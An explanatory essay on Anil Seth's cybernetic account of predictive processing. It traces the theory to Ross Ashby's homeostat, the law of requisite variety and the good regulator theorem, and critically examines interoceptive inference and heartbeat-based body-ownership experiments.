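# Anil Seth's "The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain" and the legacy of Ross Ashby

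## Predictive processing and Ashby's account of survival

Predictive processing is the theory that brains perceive and act by continually predicting the signals from their senses, comparing those predictions with the signals that arrive, and working to reduce the errors. Most accounts trace the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physiologist who described perception as the brain inferring what is probably out there from ambiguous sensory evidence. *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), by the University of Sussex neuroscientist Anil Seth, instead proposes an origin in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control in animals and machines, and above all in the work of the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972).

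For Seth, tracing predictive processing to Ashby instead of Helmholtz changes what the brain's basic job is. If the theory starts with Helmholtz, that job is to find out what is in the world, and staying alive is one use for the results. If it starts with Ashby, the job is to keep the body's vital quantities within bounds, and the brain needs perception to do that. Seth complained that the Helmholtzian view is rather passive and explains little about behaviour. This is somewhat harsh on Helmholtz, who wrote that every voluntary movement by which we change an object's appearance is an experiment on whether we have understood it correctly. But Helmholtz thought movement serves perception, and Seth takes the opposite view.

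The chapter appeared with a commentary by the philosopher Wanja Wiese and a reply by Seth in Open MIND, a collection edited by Thomas Metzinger and Jennifer Windt. It is theoretical, and Seth grants that experiments so far give only circumstantial support to the basics of predictive processing, let alone to his extensions.

### Predictions, errors and precision

A brain has no direct access to the causes of its sensory signals. According to predictive processing, it relies on a generative model, which predicts the sensory signals that different hidden causes would produce. Higher levels of the model hold general expectations (this is a kitchen) and send predictions down to lower levels, which deal with finer detail (that pale curve is the rim of a cup). The lower levels send back the error, the part of the signal that the prediction didn't account for, and the higher levels adjust their predictions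 in response.

How much an estimate should change after a prediction error depends on how reliable the error is. Reliability is measured by precision, which is one divided by the variance. Suppose someone reaches for a glass in a dim room, expecting it to be 50 centimetres away, with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. The visual signal puts it at 60 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 8. The variances are 16 and 64, so the precisions are 1/16 and 1/64, and the expectation gets four times the weight of the signal. The best combined estimate is (4 × 50 + 1 × 60) / 5, or 52 centimetres. The estimate has moved 2 centimetres, a fifth of the 10-centimetre prediction error.

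When someone turns on a lamp, the standard deviation of the visual signal falls to 2 centimetres. Its precision rises to 1/4, four times that of the expectation, and the estimate becomes 58 centimetres. The expectation is still 50 centimetres and the signal still 60, so the estimate changes only because the weighting does.

The brain also has to estimate precisions. On this theory, attention means giving more weight to signals that the brain expects to be more informative. If the brain expects too little precision from its prediction errors, its predictions can overwhelm the evidence, which is how Seth describes hallucination.

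The brain can remove a prediction error by revising its estimate or by acting to change the sensory signal. The second is called active inference. On this account, a movement begins as a prediction. To extend an arm, the brain predicts the sensations that the muscles and joints would produce if the arm were outstretched, and briefly gives little weight to the evidence that it is still at rest. Reflexes then remove the error by moving the arm.

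Actions can also improve perception, and Seth distinguishes three ways that the literature had tended to treat as one. An agent may act to find evidence that confirms its current prediction, contradicts it, or decides between competing predictions. His example of the third is a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard and colleagues described in 2006. The robot started without a model of its own shape. It made some random movements and ranked a set of candidate models of its body by how well they predicted the resulting sensations. Then it made the movement for which the best models' predictions differed most, and ranked the models again. When the experimenters removed a leg, prediction errors appeared at once, and another round of the same procedure produced a new body model and a new gait.

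Choosing actions this way requires a model of what the senses would register if the agent moved in ways it doesn't, and Seth uses this in the other half of the chapter to explain why things look real. In 2001, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë had argued that perceiving is practical mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, the rules that link actions to sensory changes. A tomato seems to have an unseen back because the viewer implicitly knows how the view would change on walking round it. Seth locates this mastery in the generative model, and proposes that an object looks more real the more possible actions on it the model covers. That would explain why people with synaesthesia, who may see colours when they look at black letters, generally don't take the colours to be part of the world, since there is little they can do to explore them. But there is also little one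 can do to a clear blue sky, apart from looking away, and it looks perfectly real. Seth's initial answer was that the brain measures richness against what it expects, and expects little of a sky. His reply to Wiese, *Inference to the Best Prediction*, instead separates looking like an object, which requires a rich model, from looking unreal, which happens when predictions about one's own actions fail. An afterimage looks unreal because it moves with the eyes, while a thing in the world would stay put. Moving the eyes across a featureless sky doesn't make these predictions fail, so the sky looks real without looking like an object. On this account, the richness of the model no longer explains by itself why something looks real.

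### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston treats predictive processing as part of a much more general claim, the free energy principle, according to which whatever persists acts as if to minimise an upper bound on the improbability of its sensory states. This improbability is called surprise, in a technical sense unrelated to the feeling. It is the negative logarithm (here in base 2) of an event's probability, so an event with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 and an event with probability 1/1024 has a surprise of 10. A fish on dry land is in a state that is very improbable for fish, and it will soon die if it stays there.

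An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to take account of every situation in which the signal might have occurred. Free energy is a quantity it could calculate:

F = −log p(s) + D

Here s stands for the sensory signals, p(s) for their probability under the generative model, and D for the gap between the brain's current guess about the causes and the guess that exact Bayesian reasoning would give. D is never negative, so the free energy F is never smaller than the surprise. Perception improves the guess and shrinks D. Action changes s and so can reduce the surprise. Seth's chapter refers at this point to a lower limit on surprise, which is a slip. Free energy is an upper limit, so reducing it restricts how high the surprise can be, which reducing a lower limit would not do.

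Friston applies the free energy principle at almost every scale, from evolution to signalling between neurons. On the broadest reading, even the shape of a fish's body counts as an implicit model of the water. Seth limits himself to brains that plausibly carry out explicit inference. He takes from Friston the view that survival comes first and perception follows from it, a view Ashby held sixty years earlier.

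### Essential variables and homeostasis

Ashby was director of research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a purely mechanical nervous system can produce behaviour that improves with experience. His recurring example is a kitten that first meets a fire. It may stalk the fire, sniff at it, or walk straight into it. The grown cat settles where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves as the fire burns up or dies down. The kitten doesn't inherit that behaviour in detail, so some process in its nervous system must develop it.

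To say what "better" means here, Ashby first needed a definition of survival that an experimenter could apply. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon be dead. Every species has some quantities like blood pressure that are so closely linked that a large change in one sooner or later changes the others. Ashby called them essential variables. An experimenter can find them by disturbing the animal and watching whether the disturbance fades or grows. An animal survives as long as all its essential variables stay within their limits.

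Homeostasis is the process of keeping essential variables within the limits needed for survival. Ashby took the concept from the physiologist Walter Cannon. For example, the concentration of glucose in the blood should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it falls below about 0.07, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and the liver turns its stores into glucose, while appetite rises and the animal eats. If it climbs too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin, and the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood. Above 0.18 per cent, the kidneys also pass some into the urine.

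Ashby then used the same terms to define adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. This definition covers actions in the environment as well as processes inside the body. A thirsty fish need only swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a way down to the river, but both are regulating the same essential variable. He even went through a motor car part by part to show that its springs, brakes and windows keep human essential variables within narrower limits. Ashby had therefore already taken the large step in Seth's argument, from regulating blood sugar to cognition in general.

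### The homeostat

The kitten needs more than ordinary feedback, which has to be set up correctly in advance. Ashby's example is an automatic pilot, which corrects every roll if it is connected properly to the ailerons but makes each roll worse, until the aeroplane crashes, if the connection is reversed. Ashby wanted a system that would change its own connections in that situation until it was stable again, and he called this property ultrastability. Ultrastability requires two feedback loops, one that corrects disturbances and another that resets the first when the correction fails.

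Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate his account of survival. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The machine's equivalent of staying alive is keeping all four magnets near the centre. Each magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at either end. The further the magnet swings from the centre, the larger the current its unit sends to the other three, where it passes through coils and pushes on their magnets. A switch sets the direction of each current before it reaches a coil, and a resistor sets its strength. These settings determine how the four units affect each other.

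With a good combination of settings, the first loop is enough, and the currents among the four magnets bring back any one that is pushed aside. With a bad combination, the pushes reinforce each other and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster. When a magnet deviates by about 45 degrees, the second loop acts. A relay closes, and a stepping switch on that unit moves to its next position, which gives new values for the direction and strength of the current. Ashby took these values from a published table of random numbers, so a new position is no more likely to be right than the old one. If the magnets still swing outwards, the switch steps again after two or three seconds. Once they return to the centre, the relay opens and the setting stays.

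Each of the four switches has 25 positions, which gives 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. In one demonstration Ashby used a single unit feeding back into itself and reversed its connection by hand, as with the miswired pilot. The first new position happened to restore stability. He reversed the connection again, and this time three positions failed before the fourth worked. In another trial he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so they had to move together, a complication he hadn't thought of when he designed the machine. The homeostat again reached a stable setting.

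### How long blind search takes

Ashby acknowledged the machine's failings. It has no memory, so if it adapts to one environment and then to another, it must start from nothing when it returns to the first. It also can't get gradually better at anything, the way a puppy gets better at walking.

The worst problem is time. Ashby supposed that any one setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in a given environment, and that the chances are independent. A single setting that suits N environments then turns up once in 10ᴺ trials. If finding a setting for one environment takes a second on average, the time for N of them is

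t = (1/10) × 10ᴺ seconds

Three environments take 100 seconds, while twenty take 3.2 billion centuries. These estimates are low, because they assume a tenth of a second per trial and the homeostat needed two or three seconds.

N in this formula is the number of environments, but Ashby thought that adding variables would be just as harmful. He had no exact calculation, so he filled square tables with random whole numbers between −9 and +9, each table representing a system in which every variable affects every other, and worked out which systems were stable. A system with two variables has about a one in four chance of being stable. He admitted that the results proved little, but they suggested that a large random system is very unlikely to be stable. He estimated that the brain has ten billion nerve cells. A brain that worked like a magnified homeostat would take for ever to hit on its adult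 behaviour, whereas a child does so within twenty years.

The search has to be shortened somehow, and a model of the environment could do this by indicating which responses are likely to work before the animal risks its life on them. Seth sees model-based control as an advance on the homeostat largely for this reason. But Ashby's figures don't show that a model is the only way to shorten the search, and in 1952 he instead dropped the assumption that every variable acts on every other all the time, so that parts of the system could adapt separately.

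### Requisite variety

In his second book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby took as given the goal of keeping the essential variables within a set of acceptable values, and asked what a regulator must be like to do this despite disturbances. Part of his answer was the law of requisite variety, by which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must cancel.

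Suppose a regulator faces nine possible disturbances, each of which leads to a different outcome under any one fixed response. With only one response, the regulator leaves all nine outcomes possible. With three, it can at best reduce them to three, and it needs nine to produce the same outcome every time. Seth states Ashby's law of requisite variety a little more strongly, saying that a controller must have at least as many states as the system it controls. In Ashby's version, the number of responses needed depends on the goal, and fewer are enough if several outcomes are acceptable.

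A regulator can lack variety in what it senses or in what it can do. A driver behind a rain-covered windscreen can't tell disturbances apart, while a man who has lost an arm may know exactly what is needed but be unable to do it. A regulator can also act too late to prevent all error. A thermostat in a water bath can't respond to a cold flask until the water has begun to cool, whereas a mouse that runs for its hole when a cat approaches acts before it is hurt. Ashby treated both responses as regulation, but considered the thermostat's kind necessarily imperfect because it responds to the error it is supposed to prevent.

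Like the thermostat, the homeostat responds only after an error, since its switches move only after a magnet has swung out of bounds. To act on early signs, as the mouse does, a regulator needs some way of selecting the right response to them. The law of requisite variety sets the minimum number of responses a regulator must have, but does not specify how it should choose among them. Ashby returned to that question in a 1970 paper with Roger Conant, in which they argued that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates.

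## What the good regulator theorem proves

Engineers who design a complicated regulator, such as an air traffic control system, often begin by building a model of what it will regulate. Cyberneticians had treated this as one useful method among several. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a considerably weaker result than the one they claimed. They argued that every successful regulator has to be a model, and concluded that a brain that keeps its owner alive has to be one too, so neurophysiologists can look for that model.

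### The set-up

The proof involves three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, S covers the bird's flight, the wind and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. Each state has a fixed probability. In the proof, a regulator is just a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state.

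In his earlier books, Ashby judged a regulator by whether it kept the outcomes within an acceptable set. He and Conant instead used the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

H(Z) is the average surprise of the outcomes, where "surprise" has the same technical meaning as in the free energy principle. It is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. It can be calculated even for outcomes that have no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl. The best regulator makes H(Z) as low as possible.

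Suppose that S is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and that the regulator has two possible responses, a and b:

| State | Outcome of a | Outcome of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

A regulator that always responds with *a* gets 0 half the time, and 3 and 1 a quarter of the time each, which leaves 1.5 bits of entropy. Always responding with *b* also leaves 1.5 bits. Tossing a coin to choose between them is worse, at 1.75 bits. But a regulator that responds with *a* in states 1 and 2, and with *b* in states 3 and 4, gets 0 every time, which leaves no entropy.

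### The proof

A regulator may vary its response within a single state and get different outcomes as a result. The coin-tosser does this in state 1, where a leads to 0 and b leads to 1. Across all four states, it gets 0 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time. If it always responded with a in state 1, 0 would become more common and 1 less common, and the entropy of its outcomes would fall from 1.75 bits to about 1.55. Similar changes in states 2, 3 and 4 would bring it down to 1.06, then 0.54, then zero.

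Moving probability from one outcome to another that is at least as likely always lowers the entropy, because it makes the distribution more uneven. A regulator that could still lower the entropy this way isn't optimal. So in any given state, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome.

An optimal regulator may still vary its response to a state when this doesn't change the outcome. If some third response also led to 0 in state 1, the regulator could alternate between that response and a. Conant and Ashby called such regulators unnecessarily complex. Keeping only one response for each state doesn't change the outcomes, and it makes the regulator a function from S to R, a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators are functions of this kind. Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal regulators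 produce the same distribution of outcomes, but the argument doesn't need this assumption.

The result narrows the search for a good regulator. In the example there are only 16 functions from the four states to the two responses, and exactly one gets the same outcome every time. However, the theorem provides no method for finding that function. Conant and Ashby wrote in their abstract that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment, but their proof does not involve learning.

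### What "model" means in the theorem

Here, "model" means only the function from S to R. Conant and Ashby started with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, moved on to maps of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and subway maps on which only the connections are right, and found no natural point at which things stop being models. They conceded that adjusting the definitions could apparently make almost any claim about models true, including their own title.

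The theorem uses "model" in a weak sense. The best regulator in the example responds to states 1 and 2 in the same way because telling them apart wouldn't improve the outcome, so nobody could tell from its response which of the two the system was in. According to the abstract, the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, but an isomorphism ordinarily preserves every distinction, and this function preserves one bit out of two. The regulator that gives response a to every state is also a function from S to R, so it is just as much a "model", although it regulates badly.

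If the regulator can also make a response c that leads to outcome 9 in every state, then always responding with c leaves zero entropy and is therefore optimal. This regulator could hardly be simpler, and it needs no information about S. Even if 9 is fatal, it scores as well as the regulator that always gets 0. By the same measure, a regulator that held blood glucose at zero would be as good as one that held it at 0.1 per cent. Applying the theorem to survival requires putting back the limits on essential variables, which the entropy measure leaves out.

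### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. He objected to its thin notion of a model and to what its proof assumes about information. Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that receives information about disturbances and would have to use it to work out the state of the system, S. In the proof, however, the regulator's response depends directly on S, as if the regulator had perfect access to it. A regulator that copied S to its output could then count as a model without reconstructing anything.

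Wentworth therefore gave the regulator only an observation, X, which may leave the state uncertain. He also replaced low entropy with high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, which solves the problem of the fatal 9. The best response to X then depends only on the posterior, the probabilities of the states given X. If two observations lead to the same posterior, there is no reason to respond to them differently. So the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it first calculates the posterior and then acts on it, though a table listing the right response to each observation would work just as well.

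To get a model inside the regulator, Wentworth added a memory and a choice of tasks. The regulator receives X and stores something about it. Later it receives a second signal, which determines its task, and it must respond using that signal and what it stored. In the example above, one bit of memory is enough, because the right response depends only on whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. But if the regulator might instead face a second task, in which the right response depends on whether the state is odd or even, it must store the exact state to be ready for both.

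Wentworth proved a general version of this. If any two different posteriors call for different responses in at least one task, then a regulator that performs optimally while storing as little as possible must have a memory equivalent to the posterior.

This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, and animals are in a somewhat similar position. What an antelope notices about a river may matter later for drinking, crossing, or escaping a lion. But the conditions are demanding, and a brain may not perform optimally or store the minimum. The theorem also concerns only what ends up in memory. Predictive processing requires a generative model, while Wentworth's regulator doesn't need one if it can arrive at the right probabilities by any means.

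### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict the claim in Conant and Ashby's title that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that covers these agents, but it uses a different definition of a model.

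They describe an agent and an environment that affect each other through actions and sensory signals, in discrete time steps and without randomness. An observer specifies a good set, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. This set restores the limits that the 1970 proof left out, which can apply to the agent's body as well as its surroundings. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some region that the combined system never leaves once inside.

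Suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating off at 23 degrees and back on at 20. Once this cycle is under way, the room is always at 20, 21 or 22 degrees when the heating is on, and at 21, 22 or 23 when it is off. An observer can therefore interpret each setting as the belief that the room is at one of the three temperatures that occur with it. These beliefs also change consistently with the thermostat's readings. A reading of 23 switches the thermostat to "off", and the "off" belief includes 23. The new belief is less precise than the reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow agents to forget.

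They proved that an observer can do this for every good regulator. In each of its states, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the region pairs with that agent state. Because the system never leaves the region, these beliefs remain true, and because the region lies within the good set, the agent always "believes" that its goal is satisfied.

The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore only one belief, which never changes. By this definition, a doorstop has a model just as a detective does, even though the detective's beliefs depend on each new discovery. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that designers must always start by building a model. The observer decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and how to interpret its states, although the system's dynamics limit which interpretations are possible.

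Seth holds that the brain's basic job is to regulate the body. One informal corollary is that any system that successfully regulates itself can be interpreted as having a model of its environment. This supports the link Seth draws between regulation and modelling, but it would apply to a bacterium as much as to a brain, and the model might be as trivial as the doorstop's.

### The Watt governor

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage closes the steam valve. When it slows down, they fall and the valve opens again.

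In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that cognition might not be computation. A computer doing the same job would measure the engine's speed, compare it with a target and calculate a new valve setting. The governor has no such separate steps. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine continually affect each other, and van Gelder thought this relationship was too subtle to describe as one representing the other. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the arm angle does represent the speed. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) attributes most of the discomfort with this kind of view to the governor's parts all acting on each other by force.

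Seth calls the governor an implicit model, because the distance of the balls from the column corresponds to things that affect the engine's output. This is roughly a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the standard equations for an engine with a governor, in which the arms settle at an angle ψ₀ from the vertical such that

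cos ψ₀ = G/k

where G is the load on the engine and k is a constant. Each load therefore has its own arm angle, and the governor's response is a function of the disturbance.

Seth also describes the governor's control as exquisite, which slightly overstates its precision. In the same equations, the speed at which the engine settles is proportional to 1/√G, so a load 20 per cent heavier slows the engine by about 9 per cent. Ashby would have expected some error, since the governor, like the thermostat in his water bath, reacts only to changes that have already happened.

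Baltieri and colleagues then derived the governor's behaviour from active inference. They wrote down a generative model in which the governor "observes" its arm angle ψ, and a hidden state x causes this observation:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

Here z and w are noise, x′ is the rate at which x changes, and α sets how quickly x returns to ψ₀. The governor can reduce its free energy by revising its estimate of x or by acting to change ψ. Baltieri and colleagues made α very large, which pins the estimate to ψ₀, so the governor never revises its expectation and only action can remove the error. They also set the precision of the observation to k/I, where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, and chose the remaining constants to suit. The result is

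da/dt = −sin(ψ₀) (k/I) (ψ − ψ₀)

where a is the governor's action. This matches the ordinary equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

The same machine can therefore be described with or without predictions and precisions. Baltieri and colleagues concluded that it is a category mistake to look for the generative model inside the governor, because the noise terms and α come from the scientist who wrote the equations. They pointed out that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They also argued that if virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error, the fact that brains can be described this way may explain little about cognition.

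This is a fair warning, but the governor example can't show that generative models exist only in an observer's description. Predictive processing includes claims about the brain's parts that neuroscientists can test, for example that some signals between cortical levels carry predictions and others carry errors. There is no comparable claim to test about the governor, where the estimate of x drops out of the final equation.

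### Being a model and having one

Seth and Tsakiris (2018), in *Being a beast machine*, distinguished between being a model and having one, which makes the disagreement easier to follow. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) applied this distinction to the governor in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. To an external observer, the governor is a model of its environment, but it doesn't have a model that it uses to make inferences. They think brains are better described as having models, although the difference is one of degree. Having a model might help explain imagination and voluntary action, and perhaps the difference between conscious and unconscious perception.

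They also proposed that scientists are justified in supposing a system has a model if this leads to testable predictions they wouldn't otherwise have made. The governor seems to fail this test, since its equations of motion already predict what it will do. The four-legged robot that Bongard and colleagues built does much better, since anyone who could inspect its candidate body models could predict its next test movement.

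The agents of Virgo and colleagues are harder to classify. They have models in the sense that their states correspond to beliefs, which change consistently as new signals arrive. But since an observer ascribes the beliefs, Virgo and colleagues accept that one could equally say the agents are models. The distinction between having and being a model conflates whether a system's states can be read as beliefs with whether the system itself uses a model to work anything out. Predictive processing, at least as Seth understands it, requires the system itself to use a model in this way.

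### What Seth can take from the theorem

Seth's chapter cites the good regulator theorem to support the claim that whatever keeps the essential variables within bounds must instantiate a model of the body and its environment. If "model" has Conant and Ashby's meaning, this claim means only that an ideal regulator, with no redundant variation, would respond in a fixed way to each state of the body and its environment. The theorem doesn't show that brains contain explicit predictive models.

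Seth doesn't claim the theorem proves that regulators need explicit models. He describes cybernetics as agnostic on that question, and he accepts that an implicit model like the governor's is enough when the environment is fairly stable and the required response to each disturbance is reasonably straightforward.

Seth has a separate reason for expecting more from brains, which is that the relation between sensory signals and their causes is often many-to-many. A dark patch on a path may be a puddle or a hole, and a hole may look dark or bright depending on the sun. A fixed response to each signal will therefore often be wrong. Seth argues that inferring the most probable cause before responding is useful to the extent that the cause threatens the essential variables.

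This is a sensible argument about trade-offs, but not a proof. Wentworth's single-task regulator also receives ambiguous signals, and a table matching observations to responses is still enough for it. But such tables can become very large. Covering every combination of 20 yes-or-no signals takes more than a million entries, and an animal with changing needs would require a different table for each need. Explicit inference is therefore a plausible solution for brains, but the evidence that they use it has to come from neuroscience.

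## Perception in the service of regulating the body

Seth's argument from Ashby takes up about a page of the 2015 chapter. As a list of premises, it runs like this:

1. An organism lasts only as long as its essential variables stay within bounds.
2. Keeping them there takes a regulator with enough different responses to counter the disturbances it meets.
3. Such a regulator must model what it regulates, which includes the body, the environment and their interactions.
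4. Where sensory signals are ambiguous, it pays to infer their most probable causes, insofar as those causes threaten the essential variables.
5. Therefore perception arises from the need to regulate the body.

Premise 1 is close to Ashby's definition of survival, and premise 2 is his law of requisite variety. The good regulator theorem supports premise 3 only in a weak sense of "model", so the argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is plausible for animals but not proved. Even if all four are true, they show only that perception is useful for regulating the body, not that this is its purpose, just as a kitchen knife is useful for opening parcels but isn't made for that. To reach a claim about purpose, Seth needs a stronger starting point. His own summary of the argument begins with the claim that the purpose of cognition, including perception and action, is to maintain homeostasis and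 the organism's internal organisation. He takes this from Ashby without arguing for it separately.

Seth rejects the idea that perception is a stage in building a general-purpose inner picture of the world, which thinking and planning then draw on. But he still holds that brains contain models, and calls his view "shamelessly model-based and representational". Many researchers had concluded from cybernetics that brains don't contain models, because simple machines with the right feedback can behave as if they had goals, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had coined the slogan that the world is its own best model. Seth also accepts that brains infer what is out there, as Helmholtz described. Reflexes inside the body can't keep an animal alive for long, so it needs this kind of perception to find food and avoid danger.

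### Falling blood sugar

If regulating the body comes first, prediction should matter most when the brain senses the body. Seth accepts this, though he admits it may seem counterintuitive because most work on predictive processing had dealt with vision. He argues that an unexpected sight is often harmless and sometimes welcome, while an unexpected level of oxygen in the blood is probably bad. His resulting theory, interoceptive inference, applies predictive processing to interoception, the sensing of the body's internal physiological condition.

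When someone's blood sugar falls, the signals from the body no longer match the brain's predictions. The brain can revise its predictions, and the person then feels hungry. It can also trigger reflexes that make the body burn fat. Or the person can find something sweet to eat, which is an example of allostasis, achieving homeostasis by changing behaviour.

Feeling hungry leaves some prediction error, because higher levels of the model expect the body to stay stable, and lasting hunger contradicts that expectation. This error goes away only if the person burns fat or eats. Which of these happens depends on precision, the weight the brain gives to errors. In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston (2016) suggest that when the brain gives a lot of weight to low-level errors from the body, reflexes release stored glucose. When it gives them less weight, the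 reflexes don't do this, and the person can cook and eat a meal instead.

Predictions are supposed to change in response to strong evidence, but the expectation of bodily stability is an odd case. If it changed to match the body's state, the error would disappear even if the person were starving. Seth speculates that something similar may happen in eating disorders, when the brain comes to expect low blood sugar and stops prompting the search for food. In a healthy person, the expectation has to persist until the body changes to fit it. Seth and Friston therefore describe these predictions as set-points, like the target temperature on a thermostat. It is debatable whether "prediction" is still a good word for something that is meant to resist the evidence.

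Seth explains emotion the same way. William James argued in the nineteenth century that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. In 1962, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer added that people also interpret those changes based on their situation. Seth merges the two steps into one process of inference at many levels, so that an emotion is the brain's best estimate of what is causing its interoceptive signals. The brain might attribute a pounding heart to exertion after a run upstairs, but to danger on a dark street with footsteps behind, in which case the person feels afraid. Psychologists already knew that expectations can influence later emotions, but Seth makes the stronger claim that the content of the brain's predictions is the content of the emotion.

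### Finding out and keeping control

The chapter compares the brain to a scientist who designs experiments to test hypotheses, and Wiese asked in his commentary what it would take for the brain to refute one. He favoured a model from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists may protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it, as long as the adjustments lead to new testable predictions. In his reply, Seth agreed that this suits the brain better than strict refutation, because Bayesian inference only makes hypotheses more or less probable. But he thought Wiese had pictured the brain testing its hypotheses one at a time, whereas Bongard's four-legged robot compares several at once.

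Philosophers often describe scientific reasoning as inference to the best explanation. Seth proposed that the brain, which has to keep a body alive, instead uses "inference to the best prediction", where the best predictions are those that allow control under a wide range of disturbances. He left the exact criteria for "best" to future work.

This led him to distinguish epistemic inference, used to find out what is there, from instrumental inference, used to bring a variable to a target. Moving one's eyes to check whether a shape is a face is epistemic, while eating to raise one's blood sugar is instrumental. Seth regards the two as ends of a continuum. Seth and Friston add that inside the body the balance shifts towards control, because experiments there are dangerous. For example, testing whether dangerously high blood pressure comes back down would require raising it to that level first.

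Seth writes that the accuracy of the robot's model of its body doesn't matter, only whether the model works. This is true of the robot's ultimate goal, which is to walk. But the robot chose its model by predictive success, which is a narrow kind of accuracy. If control had been the only test, the robot would have ranked the models by how far each one got it across the floor. The experiment is therefore a good example of epistemic inference serving control, but not of control replacing it.

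The philosophers Jelle Bruineberg, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld also put staying alive first, but in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* (2018) they concluded that the brain should not be compared to a scientist. An animal that warms itself up to the temperature it "expects" is acting much like a scientist who dishonestly alters the data to fit a hypothesis. On their ecological-enactive reading, the free energy principle describes how an animal and its environment stay well matched, and does not support Helmholtz's picture of a brain that infers hidden causes.

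Seth's turn from explanation to control brings him closer to this position, though he keeps inner models. He considers predictive processing compatible with the weaker enactive claim that nobody can understand perception without considering the body and its surroundings, but it is incompatible with the stronger claim that brains have no inner models. He objects that O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory doesn't readily explain what happens in the head while someone exercises their practical mastery. Bongard's robot shows that a machine can exercise such mastery using explicit models, but it doesn't show that brains do.

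### Heartbeats made visible

When Seth wrote the chapter, the most relevant experiments were about the sense of owning one's body. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's own hidden hand at the same time, and many participants report that the rubber hand feels like theirs. Predictive processing explains this as an inference in which the brain's best guess is that the strokes seen and the strokes felt fall on one hand, because they always coincide.

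Keisuke Suzuki, Seth and colleagues replaced the stroking with the participant's heartbeat, in an experiment described in the University of Sussex's *Heart in your hand?* (2013). Participants wore a headset that showed a virtual copy of their hand pulsing red, either in or out of time with their heartbeat. They were more likely to experience the virtual hand as part of their body when it pulsed in time.

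Aspell, Heydrich and colleagues (2013), in *Turning Body and Self Inside Out*, tried this with the whole body. Seventeen people stood with a camera two metres behind them and watched their own backs through a headset, with a flashing outline around the body. They rated how strongly they felt that the virtual body was theirs, from −3 to 3. The average was 0.88 when the outline flashed in time with their heartbeat and −0.12 when it flashed out of time. When the video showed an object of about the same size instead, the averages were −2.29 and −2.41, so the timing made a difference only with a body.

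The experimenters then moved the participants backwards with their eyes closed and asked them to walk back to where they had been standing. On average, participants stopped 10 centimetres too far forward, towards the virtual body, after the synchronous flashes and 1 centimetre short after the asynchronous ones. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of over 20 centimetres. A third measure was where participants felt touches on their backs. This shifted with the timing of the flashes whether participants saw a body or an object, although Aspell and colleagues had expected the shift only with a body.

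Later results are mixed. The same laboratory reported further effects in *Cardio-visual full body illusion alters bodily self-consciousness and tactile processing* (2018), by Heydrich, Aspell and colleagues, this time with measurements of brain activity. But *Not That Heart-Stopping After All* found that visual signals in time with the heart did not make people more likely to judge a face to be their own. *Hand on Heart*, by Moffatt, Tsakiris and Finotti (2023), reported a preregistered experiment in which 42 people felt taps on a finger either at each heartbeat or between beats, while a rubber hand was tapped in or out of step with their own. The ordinary rubber hand illusion appeared, but the timing relative to the heart had no significant effect. The journal version, *With hand on heart* (2024), concludes that heart signals combined with vision and touch may contribute little to the sense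 of one's body. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier findings, because the heartbeat controlled taps rather than flashes.

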